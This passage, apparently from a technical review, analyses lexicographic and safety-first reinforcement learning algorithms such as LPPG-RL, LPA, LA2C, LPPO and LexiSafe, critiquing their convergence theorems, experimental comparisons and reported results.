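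### Random choice of subproblem

At each update, LPPG-RL picks an objective N uniformly at random, because always working on the lowest-priority objective would only preserve the more important ones at their starting levels. It improves objective N while protecting the higher-priority ones. If the projected direction is zero, it moves up to objective N − 1. Qiu and colleagues call this subproblem exploration.

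With safety and the task as the two objectives, about half of the updates follow the safety gradient and the rest follow the projected task gradient. From equal probabilities, the average step is (0.01, 0.66, −0.67), which moves probability from c to b. Once c is rare, the projected task gradient is close to zero and the safety updates move the policy from b to a. With exact gradients and small steps, the policy ends up always taking a, as strict priority requires. Choosing the gradient at random ensures that safety improves, which LPA does with thresholds, so the user does not have to know what level of safety is attainable.

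### The two theorems

Theorem 1 of Qiu and colleagues claims convergence to a local or global lexicographic optimum. It assumes that the critics learn on a faster timescale than the policy, that the objectives are smooth, and that the step size for the policy is at most the smallest value of:

2(g_i·d) / (L_i ‖d‖²)

over the objectives being protected or improved. This condition fails when projection is needed. If g_N conflicts with a more important objective and the projected direction is not zero, d lies on the boundary of at least one half-space, where g_i·d = 0. The largest permitted step is then zero. The guarantee against losses therefore applies only to updates where no projection was necessary. LPA's cones avoid this particular problem, because every direction strictly inside the half-space has a positive g_i·d.

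The proof also relies on a standard actor-critic result for policies that follow the gradient of a single objective. LPPG-RL's direction comes from a different objective at each update, so the result does not apply directly.

Theorem 2 bounds how much one update can change each objective:

J_i(π′) − J_i(π) ≥ α(g_i·d)/(1 − γ) − 2γC_i√(η/2)/(1 − γ)²

Here η limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, and C_i is the largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. The last term has the same form as CPO's bound on constraint violations, and with the values from the CPO example it is again 140. For an objective on the boundary of its half-space, the first term is zero, so the theorem, which gives a worst-case bound and does not guarantee improvement, allows the objective to fall by as much as 140 in a single update.

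### The navigation experiments

Qiu and colleagues combined LPPG-RL with PPO and tested it on a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent had to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, in that order. It received a reward of 1 for each of up to 100 steps on the map, a penalty inside the obstacle and a reward for being at the goal. A second task had two goals in order of priority. The table gives average returns over ten training runs of a million steps each, with LPPO and LPA as baselines:

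| Task | Method | On the map | Obstacle | First goal | Second goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 | |
| | LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 | |
| | LPPG-RL, no random choice | 100 | −12 | 704 | |
| | LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 | |
| Two goals | LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| | LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| | LPPG-RL, no random choice | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| | LPPG-RL | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

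In the one-goal task, only the full LPPG-RL learned to go round the obstacle reliably. LPPO gained 313 more points at the goal but incurred 20 points of obstacle penalty, a ratio of almost 16 to 1. Weighting the obstacle less than about 16 times as heavily as the goal would therefore favour the route through it. The result was almost the same in all ten runs (the obstacle return had a standard deviation of 1), so LPPO's weight on the obstacle was probably too low. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to LPPO's sensitivity to its multiplier settings. Their tables list settings only for their own method, so it is unclear how much they tuned LPPO.

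They attribute LPA's failure in the same task to its threshold. The obstacle return reaches 0 early in training, LPA moves on to the goal objective, and the policy gets stuck on a route through the obstacle. This fits the weakness of projection near a maximum. While no sampled run enters the obstacle, the estimated gradient of the obstacle return is close to zero, so projection does little to keep the policy out of the obstacle.

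The two-goal task shows why LPPG-RL chooses its objectives at random. Without this randomness, the agent reached the second goal and usually missed the first. Qiu and colleagues explain that early runs covered too few states, which biased the gradients and made harmful directions look acceptable. Projection also protected only the poor return the agent was already getting for the first goal. When they reversed the goals' priority, the full method again reached both, with returns of 591 for the first and 426 for the second. LPPO earned 785 and 197 but still entered the obstacle.

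Under a strict order, however, LPPO ranks above LPPG-RL in all three comparisons, because it averages 100 on the most important objective and LPPG-RL averages 96 to 98. Qiu and colleagues attribute the missing points to exploration noise and count the objective as complete. This is reasonable, but it amounts to a slack of up to four points, which they don't state in either the method or the evaluation. With that slack, LPPG-RL ranks above LPPO in all three comparisons because it avoids the obstacle. In the two-goal task, LPA still ranks above LPPG-RL, with 631 against 587 for the first goal, even though it does much worse on the second.

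Two details of the environment also need correction. The printed penalty for distance from the goal is 100 times the squared distance, which would subtract about 12,800 from the return in the first step alone and make positive returns impossible. The two-goal task keeps giving reward for a goal after the agent has reached it, but the agent's state does not include which goals it has reached. The critics therefore cannot predict future reward accurately in some states, which may have affected all four methods.

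Qiu and colleagues also tested LPPG-RL on a simulated humanoid whose objectives, in order of priority, were to stay upright, move forward and save energy. Ordinary PPO with the default weights scored 571 for staying upright and 62 for moving forward, while LPPG-RL scored 543 and 108. LPPG-RL also had a lower control cost, at 16 compared with 27. It found a more useful balance but did slightly worse on the top objective. Each step upright earned 5 points, so both agents fell after only about 110 steps.

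### Distilling language models in priority order

In distillation, a student model learns to match the output probabilities of one or more teachers. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) uses projection to combine teachers that each specialize in one quality of a mathematical answer. The student generates its own answers, and the teachers give feedback on each token.

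Each answer goes through a series of checks in order of priority. An answer fails the correctness check if it is wrong, and it fails a check on a continuous quality, such as conciseness, if it scores below the average of the student's eight answers to the same problem. The first failed check determines the teacher, so a short but wrong answer goes to the teacher for correctness. If an answer passes every check, the student's target is its own current output.

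The chosen teacher may still push a token in a direction that a more important teacher would oppose. For teacher m, Jang and colleagues define the correction to a possible next token x as:

c_m(x) = log p_m(x) − log p_0(x) − average of the same difference under p_0

where p_0 is the student's distribution. They then project the chosen teacher's correction against the correction of each more important teacher, in order. This is the half-space formula again, with corrections in place of parameter gradients. It saves computing a separate gradient of the student for every teacher, which would be expensive for a model with about 30 billion parameters.

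The method makes only one pass, so a later projection can reintroduce an earlier conflict, as in the example with three gradients. It also gives very unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones. Jang and colleagues describe it as a local heuristic without a guarantee for the rewards themselves.

The main test had five objectives and four teachers. Jang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each problem from three mathematics competitions and measured how much of the best specialist's improvement over the original model the student retained:

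| Objective | Full method | No projection | Random choice of teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 91% | 54% | −54% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 70% | −2% |
| Verification | −7% | −18% | −40% |
| Efficiency | −2% | 4% | 54% |
| Conciseness | 28% | 40% | 76% |

Choosing teachers by priority accounts for most of the improvement over random choice on the top two objectives. Projection raises both further but lowers efficiency and conciseness, which is the intended trade-off. The best of the other methods that produced a single model retained 57 per cent of the gain in correct answers and 64 per cent of the gain in correct reasoning.

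The effect of projection is uncertain, however. The difference of 37 points in correct answers has a standard error of about 20 if the two errors are independent, and each version was trained only once. In a simpler test with two teachers, the same measure had a standard deviation of 15 points across three runs of the full method. Projection had almost no role in that test, because only 0.6 per cent of answers had a more important teacher to protect.

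Strict order also limits what the less important teachers can contribute. If answers pass each check independently with a probability of 70 per cent, only 24 per cent reach the fifth. Jang and colleagues suggest minimum quotas or softer priorities for longer lists.

### Projection compared with multipliers

Projection does not track past violations. If every update loses 0.0004 points of safety through curvature, a thousand updates lose 0.4, although each update passes the test. A multiplier would rise once the total loss exceeded the slack. LPA can detect the loss because it compares safety with a fixed threshold. LPPG-RL stores no reference value and relies on its random safety updates to recover the lost safety.

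The lack of memory also has advantages. In the earlier example with an overestimated recorded value, the policy could not respond until 60,000 steps after the correction. A projection method would respond at the next update. It can also settle on a random policy. With a slack of 0.3, the best policy is the 40/60 mixture of a and b. The two gradients are exactly opposed there, so the projected task gradient is zero and the policy stays at the mixture, whereas a multiplier can make it swing between a and b.

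Projection is easier to tune because it has no multiplier that needs a learning rate and starting value, and because the projected direction doesn't depend on the scale of the safety rewards. If the designer multiplies all safety rewards by 100, g_1 becomes 100 times as large, μ becomes one hundredth as large, and the direction stays the same. LPA still needs a suitable Δ and thresholds that match the scale of the rewards, and LPPG-RL's safety updates still grow with the scale of the safety rewards unless the optimizer normalizes them.

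Noise harms projection more than it harms PB-LRL. PB-LRL adds gradients with weights that change slowly, so errors in the estimated safety gradient largely average out over many updates. Projection depends on the direction of each estimate, so its errors do not average out in the same way. If the noise in the safety gradient is at right angles to both true gradients, projection removes only a fraction c² of the conflict, where c is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true safety gradients. At 60°, that fraction is a quarter. The angle tends to grow near the best safety value, because the true gradient shrinks and the noise does not. Tercan and Prabhu expect their algorithm to be sensitive to noise and suggest using a critic to reduce the noise.

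Projection also takes more computation per update, because LPA and LPPG-RL need a separate gradient of the policy network for every objective, whereas LA2C and LPPO combine the advantages first and compute only one.

The tolerance ε_i in LPPG-RL limits the loss in each update to about αε_i. It does not limit the total loss, so it is not slack in the sense of the lexicographic definition. With α = 0.01 and ε_1 = 0.5, a hundred updates can reduce safety by half a point, and the constraint allows the next hundred to do the same. With ε_1 = 0, the method cannot deliberately trade safety for task reward, so it aims for *a* even when *b* would be acceptable.

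LPA could use slack properly if the designer first trained on safety alone, as in the combination with CPO, then set the threshold to k_1 − τ and turned on the active constraints heuristic. In the example with a slack of 0.5, the policy could then move freely from a towards b, and the projection would restrict its updates only as safety approached 9.5. Tercan and Prabhu used only thresholds fixed in advance, and Qiu and colleagues kept every tolerance at zero, so neither paper tests projection with a slack measured from the best value reached.

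## Results in safety-first tasks

Skalse and colleagues tested LA2C and LPPO in three simulated tasks, each with a cost to minimize first and a reward to maximize second. They ran every algorithm ten times per task and included their value-based algorithm, LDQN. They compared these with three constrained algorithms:

- RCPO maximizes reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit.
- AproPO, by Miryoosefi and co-authors (2019), looks for a policy whose expected reward and expected cost both lie within given ranges.
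- VaR_AC, an actor-critic method by Chow and co-authors (2017), limits the probability of a high cost.

The baselines had these targets:

| Task | RCPO: expected cost | AproPO: reward | AproPO: cost | VaR_AC: in 95 per cent of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | At most 10 | 90 to 350 | 0 to 10 | Cost under 10 |
| GridNav | At most 5 | 90 to 100 | 0 to 5 | Cost under 5 |
| Intersection | At most 1 | 9 to 10 | 0 to 1 | Cost under 1 |

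These targets make the comparison uneven. A policy with a cost of 9 in 95 per cent of runs and 100 in the rest satisfies VaR_AC's limit in CartSafe, but its average cost of 13.55 exceeds RCPO's. Raising AproPO's CartSafe reward from 90 to 350 does not improve its objective, because both values lie in the target range. None of the three algorithms is designed to reduce cost further once it meets its limit, whereas LA2C and LPPO are designed to reduce it as far as possible. Skalse and colleagues accept that the algorithms produce slightly different kinds of policies, but consider them similar enough to compare.

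### CartSafe and GridNav

In CartSafe, the pole-balancing task, every algorithm except VaR_AC learned a fairly safe policy. Among the safer ones, LDQN earned the most reward, roughly as much as ordinary DQN and A2C. RCPO and AproPO came next, and LA2C and LPPO earned the least. Skalse and colleagues explain that these two earn less because they minimize cost more aggressively.

This explanation is incomplete, because some policies in CartSafe earn a high reward without ever leaving the safe region, and a lexicographic optimum would be one of them. LA2C and LPPO did well on the first objective but not on the second, so their low reward is a training failure, not a necessary result of putting safety first. One possible cause is the separate safety weight β_1. A policy that sometimes acts at random always has some chance of crossing the boundary, so β_1 may keep pushing the cart towards the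 middle even when λ_1 is zero.

Plots of the cart's path show that A2C and VaR_AC usually drove straight to the left or right. LA2C and LPPO stayed inside the safe region, while LDQN sometimes left it. Some RCPO runs were too cautious, while others earned more reward but occasionally left the region.

GridNav is a large grid with a goal region and several unsafe squares. The agent earns a reward for reaching the goal quickly and incurs a cost when it enters an unsafe square. At each step, there is a 10 per cent chance that the environment moves the agent in a random direction. LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC were about equally safe. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward, and VaR_AC earned a fairly high reward. RCPO earned a low reward because it wandered around the grid and only sometimes reached the goal. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward.

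LDQN was the safest algorithm in GridNav, so it ranks first under strict priority, even though it mostly stayed around the starting square and earned nothing. This behaviour may even be optimal, because the random moves make travelling risky. Suppose the route to the goal includes ten steps beside an unsafe square, and random moves are equally likely in all four directions. Each of these steps has a 2.5 per cent chance of ending in the unsafe square, so the chance of this happening at least once on the route is 22 per cent. If the starting square has no unsafe neighbours, an agent without slack should never set out, however large the reward at the goal.

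LA2C and LPPO mostly reached the goal, which most designers would prefer, but when a safer policy was available, they gave up some safety to do so. It is unclear how much of this trade-off was intended, since Skalse and colleagues list slack settings for the value-based algorithms but not for LA2C or LPPO.

### Intersection and graceful failure

In Intersection, the agent drives a car through a junction with dense traffic. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm had about the same cost as a random agent. The algorithms still increased their reward, and LA2C and RCPO received the most among the constrained ones, roughly matching DQN and A2C. Skalse and colleagues conclude that lexicographic algorithms "fail gracefully" by optimizing the second objective when the first is too difficult.

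If training on collisions makes no progress, PB-LRL records the random agent's cost as k_1 and moves on to the reward. Lexicographic priority requires this if collisions are unavoidable, but if the agent has failed to learn how to avoid them, the final policy is stuck at a poor local optimum. PB-LRL has no way to distinguish these cases, and doing so in the experiment would require a reference policy, such as a hand-written cautious driver, to show how few collisions are possible.

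The result also shows no effect of the safety objective. LA2C matched A2C on both cost and reward, as expected if collisions had not affected its training. They may not have affected RCPO's training either, because every policy meets RCPO's limit if a run ends at the first collision.

The cost threshold of 1 may have been trivial for one baseline to meet, but it set much harder targets for the other two. VaR_AC had to avoid all collisions in 95 per cent of runs, if "under 1" excludes 1 itself. AproPO needed an expected reward of at least 9, so it had to reach the destination in at least 90 per cent of runs.

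"Graceful" is too favorable a description for a safety application, because a car that crashes as often as a random driver is not ready for use, even if it reaches its destination more often.

### Adding more rewards

Skalse and colleagues also measured how the learning time of LA2C, LPPO and three value-based algorithms depends on the number of rewards. They generated random problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions, using 30 problems for each trial, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the rewards. They then counted the episodes until each agent's average reward became stable. Learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards, and they conclude that the algorithms can handle many objectives.

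Random problems are a weak test of this because random rewards almost never produce exact ties. Without ties or slack, the first reward alone determines the best policy. An algorithm that ignored the other rewards could reach the same policy, and its learning time would not depend on how many there were.

The value-based algorithms did use slack, set at 1 per cent of the highest action value, so its effect depends on the discount factor. If an agent earns about 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99, its action values are around 50 and the slack is 0.5. That could be more than the difference in value between two actions, in which case the lower-priority rewards would influence the choice between them. With γ = 0.9, the slack would be only 0.05.

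The test also measured when performance settled, not how good it was, so a run that got stuck early on a poor policy would count as fast learning. LA2C and LPPO used networks with no hidden layers and a separate input for each state, so the results provide little evidence about deep networks. A better test would use problems with many equally good policies for each higher-priority objective, and compare every final value with its known optimum.

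### Reward first, robustness second

Some designers want to put reward first and a safety property second. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2024) does this with robustness to sensor errors as the safety property. In its model, when the agent is in state x, it observes state y with probability T(y | x), so it sometimes chooses an action meant for a different state. A policy's robustness regret is the reward it loses because of this noise.

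A constant policy behaves the same way in every state, so a wrong observation cannot change its behaviour and its robustness regret is zero. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that constant policies are maximally robust to every kind of observation noise. However, a constant policy may be useless, which is a good reason to give reward priority over robustness. For a particular kind of noise, other policies can be equally robust, such as one that behaves the same way across the states that the sensor confuses but varies elsewhere.

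The designer may not know the real noise, so training uses artificial noise chosen so that only constant policies are unaffected by it. The second objective is:

K_2 = −½ Σ_x μ(x) Σ_u [π(u | x) − π̃(u | x)]²

Here μ(x) is the share of time the agent spends in state x, u is an action, and π̃ is the policy under the artificial noise. K_2 is zero for a constant policy and negative otherwise. Training has to maximize K_2 because of its minus sign. The gradient used by Jarne Ornia and colleagues does this, although they call K_2 an objective to minimize. At each step, the algorithm samples an alternative observation y and moves the policy's behaviour in x towards its behaviour in y.

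A higher K_2 does not always mean a higher reward under noise. Suppose an agent is equally often in one of two states, and earns 1 for going left in the first and right in the second, and 0 otherwise. The best policy earns 1 without noise and 0.9 when the sensor reports the wrong state 10 per cent of the time. Now suppose a slack of 0.1 lets the agent choose the correct direction for the reported state only 90 per cent of the time. If K_2 is computed with artificial noise that reports either state with equal probability, it rises from −0.25 to −0.16. The policy now earns 0.9 without noise and 0.82 with it. Robustness regret falls from 0.1 to 0.08, but only because the policy earns less without noise.

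The method works well when there is a safe alternative, meaning a nearly optimal policy that depends less on precise observations. If we add a detour that earns 0.95 in both states, a slack of 0.05 lets the agent always take it, which brings K_2 to zero. The agent then earns 0.95 with or without noise, whereas the original policy earns 0.9 under noise.

In the first version of the study, Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested the method in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. Their baselines included SA-PPO, a version of PPO with a different robustness term. They kept the learning rates constant, so these experiments do not test the convergence theorem. They also added the robustness objective only after a third of training. The delay gives the policy time to learn the task before the algorithm starts to make its behaviour more uniform, but it also makes the method closer to training on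 the objectives one after the other.

The results also do not show whether the priority order matters, because the learning rates gave the reward at least twice the weight of robustness, however large the slack was. The method differs from SA-PPO in both its robustness term and how it combines that term with the reward, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of either difference. A better baseline would be PPO with the same robustness term at half the weight of the reward.

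### LexiSafe

Driving often involves more than two levels of priority, such as avoiding collisions first, obeying traffic rules second and saving fuel third. Zhang, Lin, Han and Lv published a lexicographic actor-critic algorithm for urban driving in 2022. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that the lexicographic approach works with hierarchical rewards. *LexiSafe* extends the approach to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent trains only on recorded data and so cannot cause accidents during training.

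Offline training has its own danger. A critic can badly misjudge an action that does not appear in the data, and the policy may then learn to prefer that action. LexiSafe reduces this risk with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains the critics only on recorded actions, and it trains the policy to imitate the better of these actions. The version with one cost repeats four steps:

1. **Update the critics.** The algorithm trains separate critics for cost and reward.
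2. **Reduce cost.** The policy imitates recorded actions, with a weight of exp(−β_c A_c) on each. A_c is the action's cost advantage, the amount by which its predicted cost exceeds the typical cost in that state.
3. **Update the multiplier.** The multiplier λ rises if the estimated cost is above a fixed budget κ and falls if it is below.
4. **Increase reward.** The policy imitates the recorded actions again, now with a weight of exp(β_r A_r − λA_c), where A_r is the reward advantage.

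The constants β_c and β_r, both 1 in the experiments, determine how selective the imitation is. In step 2, an action with a cost advantage of −1 has 7.4 times the weight of one with +1. (The printed loss for step 4 lacks a minus sign, so minimizing it would make the best actions less likely.)

Both imitation steps change the same policy. In a simple case with fixed critics, equal learning rates and separate parameters for every state and action, training leads to:

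π(a | s) ∝ (frequency of a in the data) × [exp(−β_c A_c) + exp(β_r A_r − λA_c)]

In the three-action example, let an action's cost be 10 minus its safety reward, so a, b and c have costs of 0, 0.5 and 6. Suppose the data contain all three equally often, and advantages are measured from the average. With λ = 0, the policy takes c 83 per cent of the time and has an expected cost of 5.03. With λ = 2, it takes b 82 per cent of the time and a for almost all of the rest, so its expected cost is 0.42 and its task reward is 5.13. Most of the reduction in cost therefore comes from the multiplier. Without step 4, the policy would still take b 38 per cent of the time, because imitation never reduces the probability of a recorded action to zero.

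But step 3 requires the cost of the current policy, and Yang and colleagues suggest estimating it from a random batch of the recorded data, which gives the cost of the policy that collected the data instead. In the example, that cost is 2.17, so with a budget of 1 and their multiplier learning rate of 0.0001, λ passes 2 after about 17,000 steps and keeps rising however safe the new policy is. If the recorded cost were below the budget, λ would stay at zero even if the new policy were dangerous.

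The version for several costs instead uses the cost critic's predictions, smoothed over time. This has the same problem, because IQL trains the critic only on recorded actions. IQL's loss also gives more weight to underestimates than to overestimates, so the predictions lean towards the costlier recorded actions. A multiplier that responds to the policy would need an estimate of that policy's own cost, from fresh runs or from a method that corrects for the difference between that policy and the one that produced the recorded data.

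### What LexiSafe's bounds cover

Yang and colleagues derive bounds on cost and reward under two main assumptions. The first, coverage, is that no state-action pair is more than C times as common under the learned policy as in the data. The second is that the critic networks can represent the true values exactly and that their predictions change smoothly with the action.

Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − p, the policy from the cost phase exceeds the budget κ by at most the order of:

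c_max √[C(dL log d + log(1/p))] / [(1 − γ)² √N]

Here c_max is the highest cost per step, d is the number of network parameters, L is the number of layers and N is the number of recorded steps. Theorem 2 gives a bound of the same form for the loss of reward in the reward phase. The amount of data needed to keep both errors at most ε grows in proportion to 1/[(1 − γ)⁴ε²].

With the discount factor of 0.995 that Yang and colleagues used, the formula requires a large amount of data. For a three-layer network with 20,000 parameters, perfect coverage and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the highest possible discounted cost is 200. Limiting the error to 10 would then take about a trillion recorded steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. They acknowledge that bounds of this type may be loose for deep networks and that the coverage constant may be hard to estimate.

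A more serious problem is that the two theorems apply to different policies. Theorem 1 bounds the cost of the policy from the cost phase, while Theorem 2 bounds the reward loss of the policy from the reward phase, which is the one the agent uses. In the example with a budget of 1, suppose the cost phase returns a and the reward phase returns c. Both theorems hold, because a is within the budget and c earns more than any policy within the budget, but the agent uses c, which has a cost of 6.

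The proof also uses the critic's average error to bound its largest error, but the average can be small even when the error on a rare action is large. Suppose a critic is exact except for one action in one state, which makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded steps and has an error of 50. Its root-mean-square error is 0.5, so with C = 10 the proof's bound on the largest error is about 1.6, while the actual largest error is 50. Coverage can justify a bound on the average error under a new policy, but not on the largest error.

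For the version with several costs, the required data grow in proportion to the number of phases. This is probably too pessimistic, because every phase uses the same dataset and requiring all the bounds to hold at once normally adds only a logarithmic term.

Yang and colleagues compare their result with that of Xue and colleagues, whose agent learns by acting. They give the data requirement of Xue and colleagues' method as d²T⁴/ε², where d is the number of features and T is the length of a run. This matches the method's bound for the first objective but omits the extra factor for later objectives, which grows with the steepness of the trade-offs. LexiSafe's bounds contain no such factor because its two theorems treat cost and reward separately.

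### Results with recorded data

Yang and colleagues tested the single-cost version on twelve simulated robot and vehicle tasks from DSRL, a benchmark of recorded data for safe reinforcement learning. For each task, they trained five policies and evaluated them in 250 runs in total. They divided each cost by its budget, so a policy counts as safe if the result is below 1.

The five baselines take different approaches. BC-Safe imitates only the safe recorded runs, CPQ penalizes unfamiliar actions, and COptiDICE corrects for the difference between the recorded behaviour and the new policy's. FISOR imposes hard safety constraints. LSPC-O also learns safety before reward, but with separate models. The table gives averages over the twelve tasks, calculated from the individual results. The last column shows in how many tasks the method had the lowest cost, with reward as the tie-breaker:

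| Method | Reward | Cost | Tasks within budget | First under strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.61 | 0.70 | 9 | 0 |
| COptiDICE | 0.52 | 2.45 | 4 | 1 |
| CPQ | 0.16 | 0.93 | 7 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.42 | 0.06 | 12 | 9 |
| LSPC-O | 0.63 | 0.20 | 12 | 2 |
| LexiSafe | 0.69 | 0.56 | 12 | 0 |

(The printed average costs for BC-Safe, 0.14 and 0.94 for the two groups of tasks, do not match its individual results, which average 0.52 and 0.83.)

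LexiSafe stayed within the budget in every task and had the highest average reward. It beat its closest competitor, LSPC-O, on reward in eight of the twelve tasks and equalled it in two, but had a higher cost in eleven. In the swimming task, for example, LexiSafe's reward was 0.51 and its cost was 0.92, compared with 0.44 and 0.14 for LSPC-O.

The results table gives no measure of variation, which matters when an average is close to the limit. An average cost of 0.92 could come from four policies with a cost of 0.8 and one with 1.4. A designer who trained only one policy would then have a one in five chance of getting an unsafe one.

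### Why a cost budget is not strict priority

Despite its name, LexiSafe does not come first under strict priority in any of the twelve tasks. This is because its cost phase searches for the policy with the lowest cost, but its reward phase allows any policy whose cost is at most κ, regardless of the lowest cost found. LexiSafe therefore addresses a constrained MDP with a fixed threshold.

In the three-action example with κ = 1, the cost phase would ideally find a, which has no cost. The reward phase could then move to the policy that takes b with probability 10/11 and c with probability 1/11, because its expected cost is exactly 1. The best policy would be the same without the cost phase, but the cost phase can make training easier by giving the reward phase a safe starting point.

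Yang and colleagues say that the exact cost does not matter once it is below the budget. This makes sense if the budget represents a real limit, such as a maximum speed, but less so for collisions, where a designer would usually want as few as possible. LexiSafe could handle this case by setting its limit relative to the cost reached in the first phase, as PB-LRL does, but it would need to estimate the first-phase policy's cost accurately using data from a different policy.

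### Two safety costs

Yang and colleagues tested the multi-cost version in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with one cost for crashes and another for speed. They trained it once with crashes as the first priority and once with speed. In both cases, the algorithm first brought the top-priority cost within its budget, then the other cost, and finally increased the reward while keeping both there.

The printed algorithm would probably not produce this sequence. It takes one step for each cost and one for the reward in every round, and the step for one cost contains no term that protects the others. With small learning rates, swapping two steps within a round has almost no effect. The experiment must therefore have used separate training phases for the objectives, an option Yang and colleagues mention.

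They also compared LexiSafe with a version of IQL that maximizes a weighted sum of the reward and the two costs. They fixed the weight on speed at 1 and tried weights of 10, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 on crashes. None of these weights gave a satisfactory policy, and increasing the weight did not reliably reduce violations.

This is weak evidence against weighted sums in general, because the large weights also affect how the policy learns. IQL weights each recorded action by the exponential of its advantage. With a crash weight of 5,000, an action that raises the probability of a crash by one percentage point has an advantage 50 points lower, so its imitation weight is smaller by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Tiny errors in the critic can then determine which few actions the policy imitates. Many implementations cap the imitation weights, but a cap gives the same weight to actions that differ greatly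 in safety.

LexiSafe avoids this by using a separate critic for each cost and much smaller multipliers. Its reward phase also combines reward and cost with weights, so the comparison tests a better way of choosing and applying weights as much as it tests priority. A fairer baseline would keep LexiSafe's separate critics and reward phase but replace the multipliers with fixed weights of a similar size.

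### Which results isolate the effect of priority

The MetaDrive experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of priority, which requires changing the order of the objectives and nothing else. Swapping crashes and speed changed which cost fell first, but both costs ended up within budget either way. When all the budgets can be met together, their order doesn't change which policies are acceptable. A test of which cost takes precedence would need budgets that conflict, for example if the car had to speed up to avoid a crash. Qiu and colleagues also swapped two goals in their navigation task, but their agent could reach both in either order.

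The experiments in CartSafe, GridNav and Intersection compare algorithms with different targets. The comparison between LA2C and A2C shows the combined effect of adding a safety objective and giving it priority, but it does not separate the two because Skalse and colleagues did not train A2C on a weighted sum of reward and cost. Their tests of sequential training and of different slacks in CartSafe kept the same priority order, so they don't isolate its effect either. The methods compared on DSRL also differ in their critics, policies and training procedures, so the priority order is only one of many possible reasons for LexiSafe's higher reward.

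A more informative experiment would train LA2C three times on a task where every gain in reward carries some extra risk. One run would prioritize safety over reward, another would prioritize reward over safety, and the third would use fixed weights, set to the final values from the safety-first run. If the safety-first and fixed-weight runs performed equally well, the benefit of the priority ordering would come from finding suitable weights. If the safety-first run did better, changing the weights during training would also help.
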